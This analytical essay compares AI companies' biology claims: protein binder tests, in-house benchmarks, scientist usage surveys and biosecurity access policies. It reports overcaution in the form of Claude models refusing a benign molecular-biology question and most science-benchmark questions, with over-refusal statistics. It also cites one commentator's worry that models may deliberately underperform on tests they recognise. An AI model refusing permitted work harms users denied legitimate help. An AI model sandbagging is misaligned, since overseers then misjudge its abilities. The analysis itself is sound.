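A drug developer may care more about how many targets get at least one binder than about how many designs bind, because one good binder is enough to start with. Someone paying for each test will care about the hit rate, especially among the designs the AI ranks highest. Claude did well on this measure, with 49% of its top-ranked designs binding.

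### OpenAI's proteins

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models can design proteins "using only reasoning and code", as quoted by the Japanese news site らぼまる in *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026). This claim is more ambitious than Anthropic's, because Claude operated specialised design models, while GPT-6 was said to design proteins without them.

The laboratory tests described in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) support only part of the claim in its title. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for small proteins meant to bind five targets. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then chose their amino acid sequences, and two other models picked which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. In the second experiment, GPT-6 wrote new sequences for known structures, and 85% bound one target and 62%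 another. Neither experiment tested a new protein whose shape and sequence both came from GPT-6.

The higher rates in the second experiment are unsurprising, because a structure already known to bind is a much better starting point than none. The same applies to the antibody fragments that GPT-6 partly rewrote, about two thirds of which still bound.

凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares OpenAI's 10.9% success rate with the 19% that the specialised model RFdiffusion achieved in 2023. The comparison is useful but rough, because the RFdiffusion team tested its designs at 10 micromolar, ten times the highest concentration in Anthropic's tests. A weak binder with a *K*<sub>D</sub> of 5 micromolar would hold a target 67% of the time at 10 micromolar and 17% at 1 micromolar, so it might count as a success in one laboratory and a failure in another.

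OpenAI also reported results on MotifBench, a computer test in which models design a protein around a required feature. An unreleased OpenAI model met the test's standard with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. In 2025, when it described an earlier protein model, OpenAI had warned that computer-only tests in this field are "often of limited value".

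The laboratory partner for that earlier model was Retro Biosciences. The Decoder pointed out that Sam Altman had invested $180 million in the company. The partner this time was Onava, which develops treatments with its own AI models. Onava's conflict of interest is less obvious, but it probably benefits if people believe that AI can design proteins.

Of OpenAI's 35 hits, 18 were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for another, TrkA. If OpenAI tested about 64 designs per target and the assay gave a false positive 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false hit on a given target would be 47%. A single hit is therefore weak evidence unless the laboratory reproduces it or runs good controls. Similar caution applies to Claude's only binder for the enzyme.

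### Three results side by side

Google's closest equivalent is AlphaProteo, a specialised model for designing binders, announced in September 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) tested the designs in its own laboratory and asked three research groups at the Francis Crick Institute in London to check some of them. The groups confirmed that some binders stopped variants of the COVID-19 virus from infecting cells, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Unveils Powerful New AI for Designing Protein Binders*.

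| | Google DeepMind, AlphaProteo (2024) | Anthropic, Claude (August 2026) | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets with a binder | 7 of 8 | 14 of 15, plus one with no usable data | 5 of 5 |
| Designs tested | Tens to low hundreds per target | 1,320 | 322 |
| Hit rate | 9% to 88% on the seven successful targets | 27% overall, 0% to 80% by target | 10.9% |
| Affinity | Best binders below 1 nanomolar for four targets, low nanomolar for three | 90 binders below 10 nanomolar | None published |
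| Tester | Its own laboratory, with three outside groups | Two paid laboratories, which didn't know which model made which design | A partner company |
| Controls | Comparison with the best earlier binders | Known binders on most plates, an unrelated protein on some | None mentioned by Faisal |
| Specialised tools | AlphaProteo is one | Open-source models made and scored the designs | One model wrote the sequences, two chose the candidates |
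| Evidence beyond binding | Structures of some binders; effects on cells for two targets | None | None |
| Released | Technical report; model limited to selected testers | Prompts, designs and raw measurements | Preprint |

All five of OpenAI's targets were also among AlphaProteo's, and Claude was used on four of them. On those four, at least 43% of Claude's designs bound, compared with an average of about 20% for AlphaProteo. OpenAI's figure would be about 7% if it divided its designs evenly among its five targets.

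Claude could use ten design programs, most newer than AlphaProteo, whereas GPT-6.2 had to come up with the shapes itself, so these figures don't mean that Claude understands proteins better. For a general language model, 7% is remarkable. But a laboratory that wants a binder now would do better with an agent that runs specialised models, and Claude isn't the only one. In a separate automated project, an agent from another developer designed ten binders for one of Claude's easiest targets, and nine worked.

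### A mouse brain in 32 minutes

OpenAI's other biology showcase that autumn produced explanations, which are harder to test than binders. Scientists at PerturbAI and Scripps Research had switched off 1,947 disease-related genes in mouse brains and measured the effects in about 7.7 million cells. In October, OpenAI reported that nearly 2,000 GPT-Rosalind agents had compared the results with the scientific literature in 32 minutes.

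The speed is less surprising than it sounds, because 2,000 agents working for 32 minutes each would put in about 1,070 hours in total. The researchers guessed that a person would need several months to a year, but they didn't time anyone (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes*, 2026).

In blind comparisons, experts preferred the reports written by many agents 75% of the time. In the largest comparison, the group of agents cited more than 700 references and a single agent cited 11. A longer list of references may make a report more useful or only more impressive. The experts judged how good the explanations looked, and nobody has yet tested whether the explanations are true.

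One explanation concerns DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare brain disease called Perry syndrome. When scientists disrupted it, genes involved in making cholesterol became more active. GPT-Rosalind's explanation was that the cells might have trouble moving cholesterol around, which a laboratory could test by tracking cholesterol inside them. If OpenAI published test results for, say, 50 such explanations chosen at random, readers could estimate how often the system is right.

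### The checks that companies choose

AI companies seem willing to pay for binding tests, which take weeks, cost little by a frontier developer's standards, and produce a percentage that is easy to publicize. They less often check whether a protein has its intended shape or does anything useful in a cell. None of the three companies compared its system with human experts who had the same tools and budget. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* describes how several academic and industrial groups independently tested a university team's design model, so checks by many laboratories are feasible.

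Rivalry may explain some of the gaps. AlphaProteo came out before OpenAI and Anthropic had science products, and had the most thorough laboratory work of the three, including structures and tests on cells. In 2026 a company that waited for such tests would be reporting on an old model. Anthropic ran only simple binding tests, and it had still released successors to both of its models by the time it published.

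Cost and purpose may explain just as much. Google was introducing a tool for making binders, so it had good reason to show that the binders worked. Anthropic wanted to show that an agent could run a design project on many targets, and solving the structures of 354 binders would be expensive.

The companies seem to choose what to share mostly based on what they sell. Isomorphic hopes to earn money from drugs, so it keeps secret the model that helps to find them. Anthropic sells the agent, so it could give away the prompts, designs and measurements with little harm to its business. On this evidence, competition in the drug industry limits openness more than competition between AI developers does.

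In mathematics, one company's Lean code seems to have put pressure on the others to supply their own. This hasn't happened in biology so far. Three months after Anthropic released its measurements, OpenAI announced its binders without publishing any affinities. Few customers can understand a table of binding data, so a company loses little by leaving it out. Adaptyv Bio already runs open competitions in which every design goes through the same test. If the three companies entered one, anyone could understand the result.

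## Benchmarks and usage figures: what the companies measure

Benchmarks should let outsiders compare whole models as fairly as an open competition compares protein designs. But OpenAI wrote several of the best-documented biology benchmarks, and it decides which rival models to test and which settings to use. Most figures on how scientists use AI also come from companies that sell it.

### Three benchmarks from OpenAI

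*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers physics, chemistry and biology in two parts. Former medallists and coaches from international science contests wrote the Olympiad part, whose questions have short answers that are easy to mark. Scientists wrote the Research part, where each question should take a researcher at least three to five hours and has a ten-point marking scheme. In one chemistry question, an answer earns a full point for explaining why the usual way of making a compound offers little control over its structure, and half a point for mentioning only that the method has limits. An answer needs seven points to pass, and GPT-5 does the marking.

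At launch, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad part. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71% on the Olympiad part and 18% on the Research part. OpenAI ran the reasoning models at "high" effort without web browsing, and also ran GPT-5.2 at a higher setting. If the Research scores come from the 60 questions that OpenAI published, GPT-5.2 passed only about four more than Claude.

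OpenAI's second benchmark, *LifeSciBench*, appeared in June 2026. Liu, Ho and colleagues collected its 750 tasks from 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. In one task, the model receives data from a slice of a cervical tumour and must name the one or two targeted drugs that look most promising for the patient. It earns points for identifying the cell types, measuring the drug targets and naming suitable drugs. A model may search the internet but answers only once, and passes with 70% of the points.

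GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 25.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6% and Grok 4.3 13.0%. OpenAI tested no Claude model. Gemini came third overall but had the best score of any model on 214 tasks, so overall rank can be a poor guide for a particular laboratory. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks, 28.1% of those that included files or links, and 14.8% of those with numerical answers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026).

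The third benchmark, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), needs no judge to interpret answers. It uses simulated data for 129 problems in genetics and related fields, so the correct results are known. In one problem, a child can inherit a disease only if both parents carry a faulty gene. One parent has tested negative, but the test misses some carriers, and the model must use control samples to calculate the remaining 3.96% chance that this parent is a carrier. It must then estimate what share of potential partners are carriers, including those nobody tested. The correct answers imply about 28%. Two carriers have a one-in-four chance of having an affected child, so the final risk is 0.0396 × 0.28 × 0.25, or about 1 in 360. A model that uses only the tested partners gets the carrier share wrong and fails the whole problem.

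Li and Ho averaged each model's results over ten attempts per problem, or five for Claude Opus and OpenAI's "Pro" models. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 16.0% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 8.1%. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) said that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, scoring too high for it to distinguish between them. That forecast looks optimistic, since the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 37.1% in September.

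### Benchmarks from outside

Anthropic promoted Claude for Life Sciences at its launch in October 2025 by reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 83% on Protocol QA, against 79% for human experts. The test comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, and each question involves correcting a mistake in a laboratory procedure. Recognising a mistake in someone else's procedure is useful, but it's a much smaller job than planning an experiment.

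FutureHouse also helped to create BixBench, which tests whether an agent can answer questions about data from real biological research by writing and running code. In March 2025 the best model tested got 17% right. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's figures in The Decoder, OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, scored 75.1% and its general model, GPT-5.4, scored 73.2%, a difference of a few questions. Grok 4.2 scored 72.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.0%. The figures included no Claude model. In June 2026 Liu and colleagues described BixBench as mostly saturated.

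Li and Ho give a good reason not to build a test on real data: experts can analyse the same data in different, equally defensible ways. Suppose an analysis involves six decisions, the median in GeneBench-Pro, and at each one a competent analyst has a 10% chance of making a reasonable choice that the test's author didn't consider. Only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of competent analyses would then match the official answer. Simulated data avoids this problem but lacks some of the gaps and oddities of real studies, so a model that scores well on GeneBench-Pro may do less well on a hospital's records.

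These are the main scores, all of which OpenAI published:

| Benchmark | Author | Date | Best OpenAI model | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience, Olympiad | OpenAI | January 2026 | GPT-5.2, 77% | Gemini 3 Pro, 76% |
| FrontierScience, Research | OpenAI | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5, 25% | Claude Opus 4.5, 18% |
| BixBench | FutureHouse and partners | April 2026 | GPT-Rosalind, 75.1% | Grok 4.2, 72.8% |
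| LifeSciBench, pass rate | OpenAI | June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind, 36.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23.6% |
| GeneBench-Pro | OpenAI | June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, 31.5% | Claude Opus 4.8, 16.0% |
| GeneBench-Pro | OpenAI | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 37.1% | None listed |
| LifeSciBench, measure not stated | OpenAI | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 60.3% | None listed |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks for agents) | Outside group | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 64.6% | Claude Fable 5.1, 52.6% |
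| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, 87.8% |

### Choosing the test and the measure

Even if every score in the table is accurate, the overall impression could be wrong, because a company can choose the tests that suit its model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI said in November 2026 that it believed GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model in the world for scientists. It cited record scores on Terminal-Bench-Science and on a test of interpreting biological data. An independent tester agreed about Terminal-Bench-Science but found that Claude Fable 5.2 did better on hard physics problems (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)), so a biologist and a physicist might reasonably pick different models.

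OpenAI publishes some results in which a competitor's model scores higher. *GPT-6 Astra*, its September launch page, gives the model 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. But on three in-house tests, GeneBench-Pro, LifeSciBench and one of medicinal chemistry, the page gives scores only for OpenAI's models. A footnote explains that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 refuse most of the questions. Those refusals matter to a biologist choosing a model, but the footnote doesn't explain why the columns for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are also blank.

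The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of test. In June, GPT-Rosalind earned an average of 57.6% of the available points on LifeSciBench, but its pass rate was 36.1%. OpenAI doesn't say which measure it used for GPT-6 Astra's score of 60.3%. OpenAI's best score rose by 24 percentage points in three months if that figure is a pass rate, but by less than three if it is an average share of the available points.

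OpenAI's product page for GPT-Rosalind advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on GeneBench, the forerunner of GeneBench-Pro. Nearly all of that increase comes from using fewer tokens, which lowers the bill but hardly changes how often the answer is right. In June, GPT-Rosalind scored 1.06 times as high as GPT-5.5 with 31% fewer tokens, and 1.06 divided by 0.69 is about 1.54.

### The best of ten attempts

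In April 2026 OpenAI reported how well GPT-Rosalind predicted the function of RNA sequences. Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies with AI, provided unpublished sequences for the test, so the model could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI compared the model's ten submissions with 57 past scores by human experts. The best submission ranked above the 95th percentile, so at most two of the human scores could have been higher.

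Allowing ten attempts greatly raises the chance of at least one success, just as testing more binders per target does. If a model passes a mark on 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A headline score based on the best attempt could therefore be high even if the model usually fails.

A model no better than the average expert could still score high if only the best of its ten attempts counted. If each attempt were like a score drawn at random from the human ones, the best of ten would land at about the 91st percentile on average, and would beat the 95th about 40% of the time. GPT-Rosalind may have gained less from its extra attempts, because one model's attempts probably resemble each other more than ten experts' would. Its typical attempt could well have been better than the average expert's, but the published percentile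 doesn't show that.

The best of ten is a fair measure when a scientist who wants a new RNA molecule can make ten designs, test them all and keep the best. It is less fair when the scientist wants predictions in order to avoid those tests, because there are then no test results to show which of the ten is best.

Anthropic reported an average for a similar Dyno task. According to *Dyno Therapeutics*, a web page that summarises this part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's mean performance was above the 90th percentile of human participants at predicting sequences and above the 75th at designing them. OpenAI's figure of 95 is higher than Anthropic's 90, but Claude's typical attempt may have been better. Readers could compare the two only if both companies reported the same statistic against the same people.

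Picking the best setting has a similar effect. The scores on OpenAI's September page are the highest "at any effort", however long the model had to reason. On GeneBench-Pro in June, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 3.7% of problems with reasoning turned off, 14.4% at low effort and 28.7% at maximum effort. A laboratory that chooses low effort to save money should expect about half the advertised score.

### Tuning to the test

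OpenAI says it uses its life-science benchmark "to align progress with the needs and realities of life sciences research". This is a sensible way to improve a product, but the more a company uses a test to guide development, the less a high score on it is evidence of how well the product does other work.

This can happen even if the model never had access to the answers. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would pass 30% of all the tasks a scientist might set, and tests each on the same 100 tasks. Luck gives the scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If each version's luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score about 39% on average. The company could honestly publish that figure, but customers would find that the model passed 30% of their own tasks.

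Benchmark creators usually withhold some questions from the public. OpenAI published ten of the GeneBench-Pro problems, gave 50 others to Artificial Analysis and kept the remaining 69 private. This stops other developers from training on most of the problems and allows outside testing, but OpenAI wrote all 129 and has the answers.

OpenAI's way of writing tests can also put its own models at a disadvantage. While building FrontierScience, it discarded or changed questions that its models answered well. Suppose two equally good models each solve 50 of 100 draft questions, and 30 of those are solved by both. If the company discards the 50 that its own model solved, that model scores 0% on the rest, while the rival solves 20 of them and scores 40%. Wang and colleagues expected such a bias, and OpenAI suspected one in GeneBench-Pro too, though rivals still scored lower there. The disadvantage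 probably shrinks as OpenAI trains new models that differ more from the ones it used to choose the questions.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

The best-known argument about a company's access to a benchmark concerned FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until after the announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

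In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the group should have been more open with its contributors. He said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise, but a company can benefit from seeing the problems without training on them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model.

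Epoch then explained publicly who owned the problems and who could see them, and arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 of them from OpenAI. It also ran its own tests, and found in April 2025 that the public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI's was dishonest, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version on a different selection of problems and may have used more computing power. But buyers could not have obtained the advertised result with the model they were sold.

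By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. Anthropic had not commissioned the problems, so privileged access to them can't be the main reason models now do so well.

### What scientists report

Even a fair benchmark can't measure whether scientists use a model or get more done with it. Google has published some of the most detailed evidence on this. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of more than 600 scientists. To find scientific work among the Gemini interactions, they removed private and educational uses, kept only interactions tied to occupations in which research is common, and then used another classifier to pick out the science.

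Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said they use AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time into more research. They used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. They used general models mostly for analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised ones to make predictions and generate or classify data. These findings support Google's decision to offer both kinds and cast some doubt on the idea that general agents will soon make specialised models unnecessary.

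The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten ideas a month and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two. If AI raises the number of ideas to 15, the backlog grows by seven a month. The laboratory gains only if AI helps it choose better ideas or run experiments faster. Google sells tools that generate hypotheses, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate this problem.

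The scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying what AI produces, which can use up much of the time it saves them. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that a typical GeneBench-Pro problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. If a problem takes 30 hours and a model gets 37% of such problems right, an expert who checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones spends, on average, the checking time plus about 19 hours (0.63 × 30) on each problem. The model therefore saves time only if checking takes less than about 11 hours per problem. This assumes that the expert catches every error and learns nothing useful from a failed attempt. Better records of how an AI reached its answer could make checking faster, which could help this expert as much as a smarter model would.

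The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and people can be bad at judging how much time a tool saves. In 2025 the evaluation group METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the trial tested programmers rather than biologists, so it doesn't show that today's scientists lose time, but it does show why timing their work would give better evidence than a survey.

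Surveys also overcount AI users if enthusiasts are more likely to reply. If 32% of scientists use AI every day, and those scientists are twice as likely as others to answer a questionnaire about it, 48% of the answers will come from daily users. Wiley, a scientific publisher, surveyed 2,430 researchers in 2025 and found that 84% used AI in some form, up from 57% the year before, while 62% used it for research tasks. The share worried about made-up answers rose from 51% to 64%. Wiley licenses its publications to AI developers, though it doesn't sell a frontier model itself. Its respondents may also have been unusually interested in AI.

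### Who has the most scientists?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published usage figures that count different things. In January 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT received an average of 8.4 million messages a week on advanced topics in the hard sciences. Users sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week the previous summer, so the advanced science messages would be about 0.05% of the total. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 7.2% of conversations on its Claude website and app as scientific tasks, up from 6.3% earlier that year.

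The share of scientific use can't differ by a factor of 150 between the two companies, so most of the gap must come from how they define it. OpenAI counted only advanced topics and didn't establish how many of the people asking about them were professional scientists. Anthropic matched conversations to a list of tasks that people do in scientific jobs, which includes much more ordinary work. Google's study used a third filter. Nobody can combine these numbers into market shares, and a company with a higher percentage of scientific use may have fewer scientists if it has far fewer users overall.

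A better method would be to ask a random sample of scientists which AI products they had used that week, and for what. Many would probably name more than one. Together, the existing figures are good evidence that a large and growing number of scientists want help from AI, but they don't show which company is ahead. They are also a poor guide to revenue, because OpenAI and Anthropic both give eligible academics free access.

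## Safety documents and trials: access to biological capabilities

A model is no use to a biologist if it won't answer her questions, however well it scores on benchmarks. Anthropic probably loses customers because of refusals like those of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on OpenAI's in-house science tests. But some of the knowledge used to develop vaccines could also help someone make a weapon, so a company whose models answer every question may sell more while putting the public at risk.

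### The same question from different people

A vaccine researcher needs to know how a virus enters human cells and evades the immune system, and an attacker would need the same knowledge. Biologists call such knowledge *dual-use*. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that the abilities behind GPT-Rosalind are also dual-use.

A filter that looks only at the question will mostly block innocent people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a week, and ten come from someone planning an attack. A filter that blocks nine of those ten and 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 legitimate questions, more than a thousand for each dangerous one it blocks. A company can improve this ratio by making the filter better at telling topics apart or by finding out who is asking.

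Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, suggest where to draw the lines. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from AI. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions for them, in three groups:

- 249 questions concern the few topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. A model should refuse these for ordinary users.
- 149 concern dual-use research. A model should refuse these for the general public but answer them for verified scientists.
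- 144 are harmless, or come close to a dangerous topic without giving anything dangerous away. A model should answer these for everyone.

The benchmark's "refuse" score combines the first two groups, so a high score is not always better. A model that refused everything in the first group and answered everything in the second would score 63%. That behavior would be ideal for a vetted virologist but too lax for the public.

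### OpenAI: vet the customer

In the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI says it trained the model "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries" and relies on vetted access as the main safeguard. It still trains the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. On OpenAI's general models, automated monitors can block an answer in real time, but OpenAI doesn't use them to block answers on GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Instead, software and sometimes specialists look for signs of misuse after the user has the answers, and OpenAI can then restrict or withdraw access.

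Much therefore depends on the application for access. During the preview period, OpenAI used its *Request access* page to ask organisations for research with a clear public benefit, a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. The person applying also had to show government identification. OpenAI checks the organisation, and the organisation then decides which of its staff may use the model.

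OpenAI's review should keep out a stranger with a false company name, but it is weaker against a trusted employee. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, although some experts dispute the evidence. Such a laboratory would probably pass the review easily.

The model has two access tiers. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the 5.5 model with its own safeguards. Rosalind Research is for "frontier biological work" and requires a further review. OpenAI checks Discovery customers less thoroughly than Research customers but says it monitors them more strictly.

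Only some organisations in the Research tier can use GPT-6 Rosalind. For large customers, the model stays off for the first two weeks unless an administrator turns it on. OpenAI had said in a September update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) that all eligible organisations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models. Unless "eligible" was meant to allow for a later split into tiers, OpenAI has become stricter than it said it would be, giving up some sales of its most expensive model.

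At the same time, OpenAI has widened access to the programme as a whole. For example, its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced a free academic plan in October. OpenAI approves each laboratory separately.

### What the Rosalind cards test

OpenAI ran six tests of potentially dangerous abilities on GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The largest gain over GPT-5.5 was in finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, from 44% to 53%. Customers want this skill, but it could also help someone whose dangerous experiment keeps failing.

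The two design tests were more reassuring. In one, the model had to find the single working binder among five very similar proteins. It succeeded about 3% of the time, and OpenAI's threshold for concern is 50%. OpenAI claims in the card that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test but one, but the card's tables show it scoring lower on three, two of them by less than a percentage point.

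OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, covers the next version. It keeps four of the six tests and replaces the two design tests with four others, on the virus shells that carry gene therapies, the function of a human protein called SHP2, how coronaviruses enter cells, and how bacterial viruses evolve alongside the loops of DNA that bacteria carry. The new tests are closer to specialist research, which suits a model meant for specialists, but readers can't follow progress on the old design tests from one version to the next.

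### Free access for defenders

OpenAI also gives GPT-Rosalind to people who protect against epidemics. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced sponsored access for developers working on early detection, screening and similar defences, and access for selected US government bodies and allied partners. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers approved projects free use of the model from their own software.

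Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and tests possible treatments for new biological threats, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days of an outbreak. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes.

These groups often need information that strict safeguards would block, so there is a good case for giving them special access. The programme also gives OpenAI contacts in government and good publicity. Its success will depend on whether the defenders produce something useful, such as a faster warning system, and it is too early to tell whether they will.

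### Anthropic: one model, two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, on 9 November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. OpenAI gives vetted biologists a model with extra training in biology, whereas Anthropic gives them the model it sells to everyone, with different safeguards.

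The safeguards on Anthropic's public models have annoyed many biologists. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a comparison by researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick. In September they asked several models about saponin, a soap-like plant compound. Laboratories use it to break open human cells in a patient's sample so they can remove the human DNA and identify the remaining microbes.

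Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a question from Quick, an expert molecular biologist. The older Opus 5 answered it, and Quick gave it 75%. All four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also answered. Two of them scored 85% at their highest effort settings, one for about five cents. This was a single question, and Quick both wrote it and marked the answers. But the refusal almost certainly protected nobody, and two researchers turned to Anthropic's competitors because of it.

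The researchers also complain that Claude's refusals are inconsistent. Within one week, Opus refused a test question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Such inconsistent filtering blocks students and does not reliably stop dangerous users.

Anthropic has since made the filters around Opus 5.5 less strict. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the model answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless and borderline questions on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, an increase of about 28 questions. It continued to refuse about 99% of the high-risk ones. Opus 5.5 still fails to answer more than two in five of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. It probably fails to answer a smaller share of everyday biology questions, because the benchmark deliberately includes questions that sound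 risky.

### Google: filters and a waiting list

Google limits access to Co-Scientist partly through a waiting list. Admitting researchers gradually gives the company time to notice problems, but it doesn't by itself show that a user is trustworthy.

Co-Scientist also reviews the user's research goal for safety before its agents start, then reviews the hypotheses they produce, according to its developers' February 2025 preprint. The developers tested it with 1,200 deliberately dangerous goals covering 40 topics and reported that it reliably rejected them. The result is encouraging, but outsiders can't easily repeat the test because the goals are too sensitive to publish.

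Google doesn't vet ordinary users of Gemini, so it has to rely on refusals and filters. These became much stricter for Gemini 3.1 Pro after its release. SecureBio found that the model's score on high-risk questions rose from 46% to 74% between two tests. In the first test the model itself refused questions, while in the second a separate filter was responsible for nearly all the refusals.

A score of 46% means that the model refused about 183 of 398 questions. Even if all of those were in the most dangerous group, the model did not refuse at least 66 of the 249 questions in that group. At 74%, the model could have refused the whole group, but the total doesn't show whether it did.

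### How dangerous do the companies think their models are?

Each company has a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and which safeguards those abilities trigger. The companies use confusingly similar names for different thresholds. OpenAI's "Critical" is its highest level, but Google's "Critical Capability Level" is closer to OpenAI's "High".

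| Company | Help for people with modest skills or resources | Help for experts, or with new kinds of weapon | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Critical | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra: High, not Critical |
| Anthropic | Lower threshold, for known weapons | Higher threshold, for new weapons | Claude Opus 5.5: treated as reaching the lower; Claude Mythos 5.2: has not crossed the higher |
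| Google | Critical Capability Level, with an earlier "alert" level | No separate judgement for these models | Gemini 3 Pro: reached the alert level; Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro: below the Critical Capability Level |

Google's judgements, as summarised by Marshall and colleagues, concern older models than the other companies' judgements do. Google still added safeguards to both models as a precaution. It's hard to tell whether those models were less dangerous than their rivals or whether Google required stronger evidence before saying that a model had crossed the threshold. Each of the three companies also writes its own definitions.

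A company also has a commercial reason to avoid the higher thresholds, since crossing one may require it to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that OpenAI's newest general models deserve the Critical label for biology but is not sure. Their scores on some biological tests fell slightly, and he worries that models may recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. He agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that the company's tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

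### What outsiders can check

| | OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Google, Co-Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Research organisations, government bodies, US university laboratories | Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity | Individual researchers; companies through Google Cloud |
| Who decides | OpenAI approves the organisation, which chooses its users | Anthropic | Google |
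| Main protection | Vetting, then monitoring for misuse | Vetting; the public version, Fable, has strong filters | Gradual admission, and safety reviews of goals and hypotheses |
| What outsiders can test | Refusals by OpenAI's public models | Refusals by Fable and Opus | Refusals by Gemini |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio staff got access to OpenAI's new flagship model 22 days before its release. OpenAI gave them several versions, including one without the outer filters that block dangerous biology questions, which let them see whether the model itself would refuse to answer.

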